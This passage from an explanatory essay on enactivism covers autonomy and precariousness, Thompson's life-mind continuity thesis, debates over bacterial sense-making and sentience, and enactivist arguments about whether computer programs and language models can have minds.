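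Di Paolo and Thompson point out that closure alone is too easy to achieve. In a cellular automaton such as Bittorio, the cells can hold one another in a stable state, which makes a closed network. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness, meaning that each process would stop without the network, even if outside support remained. A living cell's metabolism, for example, ends when the membrane tears. They call a system autonomous if it is both closed and precarious. Such a system is always running down, so "autonomy" here does not mean independence.

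### Mind in Life

Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) brought these ideas together. Its central thesis is life-mind continuity, the view that mind has the self-organising features of life in an enriched form. In *Précis of Mind in Life* (2011), Thompson groups five ideas under the enactive approach. Three restate themes of *The Embodied Mind*: cognition is skilful know-how, a creature brings forth its world instead of representing it, and the study of the mind has to include experience. The other two concern autonomy. Living beings are autonomous agents that maintain themselves and thereby bring forth their own cognitive domains. The nervous system is also autonomous. It generates its own patterns of activity and creates meaning instead of processing information as a computer does.

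*Mind in Life* gives all five ideas a fuller biological basis and uses it to restate the problem of consciousness. Thompson starts from the double sense of the body that the 1991 book took from Merleau-Ponty. A doctor can examine a patient's hand as living tissue, while the patient feels it from the inside. The "body-body problem" is how a living body comes to be a lived body, one that is felt from the inside. It replaces a question philosophers often ask, which is how anything physical could give rise to something mental when the two are defined so that they share nothing.

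This means both sides of the question involve life, so the gap no longer separates two wholly different kinds of thing. The gap remains, and Thompson says he does not propose to close it. He hopes to give scientists and philosophers better ways to approach it.

He also answers the zombie argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers popularised. A zombie is physically identical to a conscious person and behaves the same way but has no experience. According to the argument, if such a being is conceivable without contradiction, no account of physical structure and behaviour can fully explain consciousness.

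Thompson doubts that anyone has conceived of a zombie in the necessary detail. Following Husserl, he argues that to see a cup as a solid object, a person must be tacitly aware that moving would bring its other sides into view. That awareness depends on experiencing one's own body in movement. If so, bodily experience helps make perception possible, and a being without bodily experience could not perceive as people do.

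A defender of zombies can reply that the nervous system might track movement without any feeling, as sensors in a robot's joints do. Husserl described how perception works in beings who have experience, but this does not show that perception must work that way. Thompson acknowledges that he has not proved zombies logically impossible. His argument works better as a demand that philosophers justify their claim that they can imagine zombies.

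### Does a bacterium create meaning?

Some enactivists think the idea of sense-making goes too far. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, agree that cognition is embodied activity and that its basic forms involve no representations. But they deny that basic cognition creates meaning. They start from covariance, the kind of information they think natural science can account for. For example, the number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings can't be true or false. What Hutto and Myin call the "hard problem of content" is the task of getting from such information to content that can be true or false. They think content arises only with language and other social practices. They prefer to describe what bacteria do as "informationally sensitive responses to natural signs".

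In *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, Kee (2018) replies that enactivists mean something different by "meaning". In phenomenology, things have sense when they show up as significant. A chair, for example, shows up as something to sit on. This happens before anyone forms a statement about the chair, so it does not require the kind of content that worries Hutto and Myin.

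That is a good defence of sense-making in people and many animals, but a weaker one for bacteria. Nothing "shows up" for a creature that has no experience, and Kee himself would reserve the phenomenological notion for sentient creatures. If sugar's meaning for a bacterium consists only in how the cell regulates itself, Hutto and Myin can accept the facts and object only to the word "meaning". Enactivists who think it consists in more than that still have to explain what else is involved.

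Mario Villalobos and his co-authors object to an earlier step, the claim that organisms have purposes of their own. They consider this claim not naturalistic enough and return to a stricter version of Maturana's theory. Their position is attractive because once a biologist has explained how the bacterium's sensors affect its flagella, adding that the cell swims "in order to" feed does not identify another cause.

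Huffermann (2025) defends purpose in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being* with a comparison from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Salt and plant roots both respond to water, but the salt merely dissolves, while the roots change their direction of growth in a way that reflects water's role in keeping the plant alive. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* examines a related approach that explains purpose through self-maintaining organisation. On such an account, the roots' growth has a purpose because it helps maintain the organisation that makes the growth possible, and this purpose is not an extra force alongside the chemistry.

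This answers the charge of mysticism, but it yields a modest notion of purpose. Natural selection offers a rival account, in which roots are for finding water because plants with water-seeking roots left more descendants. The two accounts disagree about a Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies. Selection easily explains the journey, but the journey does not help the salmon stay alive. Di Paolo and Thompson say the norm is an organism's "continued existence and flourishing". That covers the salmon only if flourishing can include reproduction even when it ends the organism's life, and the argument from self-maintenance does not show why it should.

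### From cells to people

Tom Froese and Di Paolo raised another difficulty from within enactivism in 2009. They asked whether human thought, if it is a form of sense-making, takes only more of the same biological organisation, and if so, why basic biological principles seem unable to explain it. A hunger striker, for example, cares about something more than staying alive.

Enactivists reply that new kinds of self-maintenance arise on top of metabolism. Habits of perceiving and acting can sustain themselves through practice, and so can patterns of interaction between people. In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo introduced the term "participatory sense-making" for making sense of something through interaction with other people. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping the same way as each tries to let the other pass, so their encounter briefly has a pattern that neither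 intended. In a conversation, similar mutual adjustment can produce an idea that neither person would have reached alone. Later work extends this account to language. On this view, a hunger striker could be acting on norms that come from a shared political life and not from metabolism.

This is a promising account of where human norms come from. It does less to explain how someone thinks of a city they have never seen, which was already a weak point of the 1991 book. Enactivists have also set the lower limit of cognition differently. In 2011 Thompson wrote that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings but is not cognitive, if cognition means being directed towards objects that one can experience from different sides. In a later chapter, Di Paolo and Thompson define cognition in its most general form as sense-making, which would include the cell.

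### Responding to value and feeling it

Even if sugar matters to a bacterium, the bacterium may not feel anything. In a 1987 discussion with the Dalai Lama, Varela was willing to call an amoeba sentient because it seeks some things and avoids others, but he said it had no consciousness of pain or pleasure. Thompson's 2022 paper uses "sentience" more strictly, to mean the capacity to have feelings that are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral.

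Thompson considers how an enactivist might argue that all living things are sentient. An adaptive, autonomous system responds to events as good or bad for it. Such responses seem to require attraction or repulsion, which seem to be feelings. Thompson finds that the argument fails when it moves from response to feeling. A cell could respond to what is good or bad for it without anything feeling good or bad to it, and biologists can apparently explain its behaviour without mentioning feeling. He notes that Jonas, Weber and Varela never explained how response and feeling are connected. Immune systems and insect colonies also pose a problem, because they may be autonomous too, but people don't usually think of them as sentient individuals.

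Experiments have not shown that single cells feel anything, either. Arthur Reber and František Baluška, who hold that all cells are sentient, point out that anaesthetics that make people unconscious also stop some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so cells that stop responding need not have lost any feeling.

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems. He no longer finds his reasons compelling, and he does not conclude that bacteria feel nothing. He now thinks one of those reasons rested on a confusion between having a feeling and being able to recognise it as one's own.

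Thompson is also unconvinced by a more recent case for the restriction. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that a marker of consciousness is "unlimited associative learning", an open-ended ability to link new and complex stimuli and to revise those links. They find it in most vertebrates and in some other animals, such as octopuses and honeybees. Thompson replies that even if the marker can show that an animal is conscious, its absence doesn't show that a creature isn't. He adds that researchers couldn't check the marker without already knowing which animals are conscious. He thinks theories of sentience in general face this circularity, since researchers need a tested theory to find out which creatures feel, but can't test one without some idea of which creatures feel.

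Godfrey-Smith thinks bacteria have minimal cognition, but writes that when one looks at what they do, feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson readily sees feeling in what they do, and says his perception of life changed when the biologist Lynn Margulis showed him her films of microbes.

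## Why do enactivists deny that a computer program has a mind?

If meaning comes from an organism's efforts to stay alive, a computer program seems to have no meaning of its own. It needs no food, and a wrong answer does it no harm. Enactivists generally conclude that a program has no mind, but they rely on three different claims, which set machines very different tests:

- Cognition needs a body that acts. A robot with sensors and motors could pass, but a program that only processes text would fail.
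- Cognition needs a body that maintains itself. A machine could pass only if its own activity kept it in existence.
- Cognition needs biological life. Only an organism could pass.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. The kitten experiment, for example, concerns movement and has no bearing on metabolism.

### Who claims what

*The Embodied Mind* gives most support to the claim about acting. It praised Rodney Brooks's robots, which dealt with the world directly through loops of sensing and moving. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, point out that the book called this work a "fully enactive approach to AI", and that many enactivists would no longer say so. Brooks's robots did not produce or repair themselves, so the 1991 book clearly did not make self-maintenance a condition of enactive AI, though praising a robot as a way to study cognition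 doesn't amount to crediting it with a mind.

The claim about self-maintenance comes from the later work on autonomy and adaptivity. Thompson's *Mind in Life* supports it but is inconsistent about whether biological life is also necessary, as the philosopher Michael Wheeler shows in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011). According to Wheeler, Thompson says that an autonomous system need not be "a self-producing bounded molecular system", and gives nervous systems and insect colonies as examples. This would allow an autonomous system made of non-organic materials. Elsewhere, Thompson says that minimal autonomy requires large molecules organised in the autopoietic way. Wheeler takes the more permissive statement as Thompson's considered view, because otherwise the nervous system would not be autonomous and could hardly support cognition.

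The claim that only biological life can have a mind has the least support in these texts. Even Maturana and Varela, who equated living with cognition, defined life by its organisation, not its chemical ingredients. Froese and Ziemke say only that particular materials and flows of energy might matter as much as organisation.

### Why sensors and motors are not enough

Brooks came to suspect that his field had missed some general truth about living systems, since its robots could not match even insects. Froese and Ziemke try to identify what was missing. They accept that a mind needs a loop in which a system's actions change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next action. But a thermostat has such a loop too, even though its goal comes from the people who made it and set the temperature.

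Adding parts to the loop does not make the goal the machine's own. Parisi gave a robot two extra inputs to stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs change what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke argue that saying the robot wants a drink is at best a metaphor. The designer labelled a signal "thirst", and the robot would behave the same way under any other label.

Enactivists explain what a program lacks by drawing on Hans Jonas's comparison of an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. An organism has to keep going to exist, whereas a torpedo exists whether or not it is running. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, but a bacterium whose metabolism has stopped for good is dead. Frozen embryos are a difficult case for this contrast because doctors can revive them even though their chemistry has almost stopped.

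Froese and Ziemke turn the contrast into two design requirements:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
2. It must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a "viability constraint", meaning the limits within which it can continue.

These correspond to autonomy and adaptivity. Froese and Ziemke consider both necessary for sense-making, without claiming that they are sufficient for a mind.

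They use an imaginary robot, which has to keep moving on a table without falling off, to show why regulation alone isn't enough. Bourgine and Stewart counted this robot as cognitive but not autopoietic, whereas their self-repairing membrane was autopoietic but not cognitive by their standard. Suppose the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes no difference to it. This is a good objection to letting an observer choose the limits, but it is weaker against the original rule, because a fall might break the robot whatever anyone had decided.

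Self-generated identity is much harder to engineer than regulation, and Froese and Ziemke call this the "hard problem of enactive AI". Engineers who specify a robot's parts have already decided what the robot is. Evolving robots by artificial selection doesn't avoid this, because someone must first specify the individuals to select from. Froese and Ziemke therefore suggest designing an environment where an agent can form itself, much as the ring formed in the 1974 simulation. They add that enactivists disagree about whether a simulated autonomous system would be autonomous or would only model autonomy.

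Some later enactivists have set a goal for artificial agents that does not involve metabolism. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) examines a proposal to build agents with "sensorimotor autonomy". Their patterns of sensing and acting would sustain themselves, as habits do, and would give the agents values and norms. If this worked, a machine could meet a version of the self-maintenance requirement without being alive.

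### The functionalist case

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so they see no reason why a machine that does the right things should lack a mind. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets out this case for language models before rejecting it. Someone who reads that it will rain, and knows that umbrellas keep rain off, decides to take an umbrella. A language model can draw the same conclusion from what it has learned about the world from a huge amount of text. It can't see the rain, but neither can a person who learns about it from a newspaper, and although it can't pick up the umbrella, it can tell someone else to. If thinking is what happens between receiving the information and making the decision, then having a body affects only how information gets in and how decisions get out.

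An enactivist will answer that the word "rain" means something to the model's users but not to the model. Functionalists can then ask what self-maintenance would add. A cell's chemistry may explain why the cell persists, but it is not obvious how persisting would make any of its states about rain.

Wheeler raises a related difficulty within Thompson's own theory. Thompson defines cognition as sense-making, which requires autonomy and adaptivity. Autopoiesis adds to autonomy only the requirement that the system exist in physical space and make its own physical boundary. If the building blocks of organisms had been autonomous without making such boundaries, they would still have been distinct from their surroundings and able to regulate themselves, so the theory would explain the origin of cognition just as well.

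One possible answer is that a system without autopoiesis has only the purposes an observer attributes to it. But on Thompson's account, a system has purposes of its own when its parts produce one another. Wheeler replies that this is already true of any autonomous network.

This creates a dilemma for the thesis of life-mind continuity. If autonomy doesn't require autopoiesis, a lifeless robot could have cognition, and a living thing would be a cognitive system with a physical boundary added. Life would then be an enriched form of cognition, whereas the thesis seemed to be that cognition is an enriched form of life. If autonomy does require autopoiesis, life and cognition coincide and no lifeless machine can think. But then cognition was present from the first cell, and the thesis no longer explains how it arose from something simpler. Wheeler compares this to panpsychism, the view that mind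 is present in all matter. He prefers to say that living things have some features that are not mental, and that these give rise to minds when enriched in certain ways. He thinks the concepts of information and representation may help to explain how.

The dilemma shows that continuity alone cannot rule out a lifeless mind. Birds and aeroplanes fly by the same aerodynamic principles, but aeroplanes do not need feathers. To exclude machines, an enactivist has to show that self-maintenance is necessary for a mind, not just that minds first appeared in things that maintain themselves.

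Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, argues that enactivism based on autopoiesis is itself a kind of functionalism, because autonomy is defined as a pattern of organisation, without reference to any material. Anything with the whole pattern of self-production and adaptation, whether made of carbon or silicon, would be both alive and cognitive. Gonçalves takes the functionalist idea that different materials can do the same job and applies it to the organisation of a living thing rather than to separate beliefs and desires.

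This makes artificial minds possible in principle, but an ordinary program still doesn't qualify. A chess program on a laptop may do everything that a theory of chess-playing requires, but it does not produce or maintain the laptop. On this reading, enactivists and other functionalists disagree about which functions matter, not about whether a mind can be made of silicon.

Di Paolo denies that enactivism is a form of functionalism. He holds that the two differ most clearly over precariousness, which depends on an aspect of matter that no description of roles can leave out. A cell, for example, has to keep rebuilding itself because its materials break down. His argument counts against any functionalist who treats the material as a neutral platform. But many materials break down, so Gonçalves could include the need for constant rebuilding in the pattern that a machine must realise.

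### Whose mind is extended?

The extended mind poses a similar problem, because Otto's notebook is not alive. If life and mind both end at the organism's boundary, the notebook can't be part of Otto's memory. Wheeler had already argued that enactivism and the extended mind are therefore incompatible. Di Paolo (2010), in *Extended Life*, says that this conclusion is correct "but for the wrong reasons".

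Di Paolo regards cognition as a relation between an autonomous system and its surroundings. He infers that it has no location, either inside the skin or outside it, and so denies that an organism's boundary is also the boundary of its cognition.

Wheeler calls this point about location a red herring. His laptop sits on something that counts as a table only because of how people use it, yet the table still has a location. This is a fair reply, since something can depend on a relation and still be somewhere.

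Di Paolo's other argument still holds. Defenders of the extended mind explain when a notebook belongs to a cognitive system, but they take for granted that there is already someone, Otto, for it to belong to. They rely on intuitions about human minds to decide what counts as cognitive. Enactivists, by contrast, say that Otto is a single cogniser because he is an autonomous system, one that has to keep itself going.

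Gonçalves tries to reconcile the two views by treating Otto and the notebook as one autonomous system, held together by reading, writing and remembering. This system does not easily meet the requirement of precariousness. If Otto loses the notebook, he goes on living and the notebook stays intact, although one way of remembering has stopped. Wheeler adds that such a system would have an odd mixture of purposes, some arising from Otto's life and some imposed by the notebook's designer. Enactivists attribute purposes to a system as a whole, so they can't easily divide them between its parts.

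### A library that talks

Given some text, a language model scores every word or piece of a word that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Barandiaran and Almendros assess these models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009:

- **Individuality.** An agent produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
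- **Normativity.** Its norms arise from what it needs in order to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its actions. When a nurse moves a hospital patient, the patient may benefit but is not the one acting.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model does not meet the condition of individuality, because people and equipment outside it keep it running. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever it computes.

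The model's norms also come from outside it. During training, a formula called a loss function measures the model's errors, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce them. People choose the formula, and the model's existence is not at risk when it does badly. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that models don't detect their mistakes unless someone prompts them to check. This evidence is weak, because the two researchers also report that developers have built self-checking into newer "reasoning" models. A system can also detect an error without being worse off for having made it.

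They think a model only partly fails the asymmetry requirement. A model responds to a prompt, but it also takes its own output as input, so it helps determine what it does next. Developers extend this when they add memory, planning and tools to turn a model into an agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks" rather than dismissing it as mere statistics. They think the model has no purposes of its own, but its sentences have the structure of purposeful speech because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from.

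If one accepts the three conditions, it follows that today's programs have no mind, but this may not be true of every future system. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an individual can arise from a network of habits as well as from metabolism. A software agent that keeps notes, acts on them and revises them has a loop of roughly this kind. But the loop doesn't seem precarious, because notes on a disk remain while the agent does nothing, whereas a person's habits fade without practice.

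Enactivists have also asked what happens to the people who talk to these systems. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) argue that participatory sense-making can't happen with a language model, because it requires two autonomous agents, and only the person is one. They call what happens instead "susceptive" sense-making, from a Latin verb meaning to take up. The human takes up the whole meaning of the exchange and is the only one with a stake in it. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or worried, or try to change how the speaker sees it, while a chatbot can carry on in the same tone.

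Cuffari and colleagues suggest that this smoothness gives people more interpretive work to do, drawing on several studies of chat records. In one, users told ChatGPT that they were about to supply some files, and it gave a long answer before they had finished setting up the request. In another, ChatGPT 3.5 did less than expert human listeners to check that it had understood. These findings concern particular products, one of them several generations old, and better design might remove the faults. They also can't show that the chatbot lacks a mind, since some people are bad listeners too. Cuffari and colleagues take that premise from an earlier analysis by Barandiaran and Almendros and apply the argument to conversation without adding independent evidence for it.

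### What success at tasks can show

Cuffari and colleagues report that chatbots' conversation is now superficially indistinguishable from a person's, and that AI agents take on jobs such as managing a calendar or preparing a presentation. The argument from self-maintenance concerns the kind of system something is, so these abilities don't refute it. A program could pass every test and still play no part in keeping itself in existence. Failure wouldn't confirm the argument either, since enactivists credit bacteria with sense-making even though bacteria can't do any of these things.

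High performance does count against some related predictions. Barandiaran and Almendros recall that critics of AI, including Varela and colleagues in 1991, thought common sense depended on bodily skills that are hard to describe explicitly. These critics therefore expected that computers could not hold an open-ended conversation. Language models can do so without a body that moves and senses, although they learned from texts written by people who have such bodies.

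Froese and Ziemke also predicted that a machine generating its own identity would be unusually robust, because it would protect its whole organisation, including the mechanisms that do the protecting. The prediction would lose support if machines without this ability coped equally well with damage and unfamiliar conditions.

An enactivist can give up such predictions and say only that self-maintenance is part of what having a mind is. Critics can then fairly ask for some other reason to believe this, since no behaviour would count for or against it. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise this challenge about adaptivity, the requirement that an organism monitor and evaluate its own condition. If blind physical mechanisms can do this, a computation can describe the same steps, and they ask what more a mind would need. If the organism must first grasp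 what its condition means, then something has to evaluate the evaluation, and so on without end. If the additional requirement is experience, enactivists still have to explain where experience comes from.

Froese and Ziemke concede that they cannot prove by logic alone that meaning comes from a precarious metabolism. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also appeal to experience, following the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. Each of us experiences a world in which things matter, and we perceive other animals as subjects too, so it is reasonable to suppose that they also have meaningful worlds.

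People also feel that they are talking to someone when they use a chatbot. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the experience of conversation is real but the partner is a "phantom". If perceiving a subject counts as evidence for a bird, an enactivist needs a reason to discount it for a chatbot, and the reason can't simply be that chatbots aren't alive. The best available reason is that chatbots learned from human writing, so they would sound like people whether or not they had minds, whereas birds didn't learn their behaviour by copying us. But this reason would not apply to a machine that had developed its behaviour without human examples.
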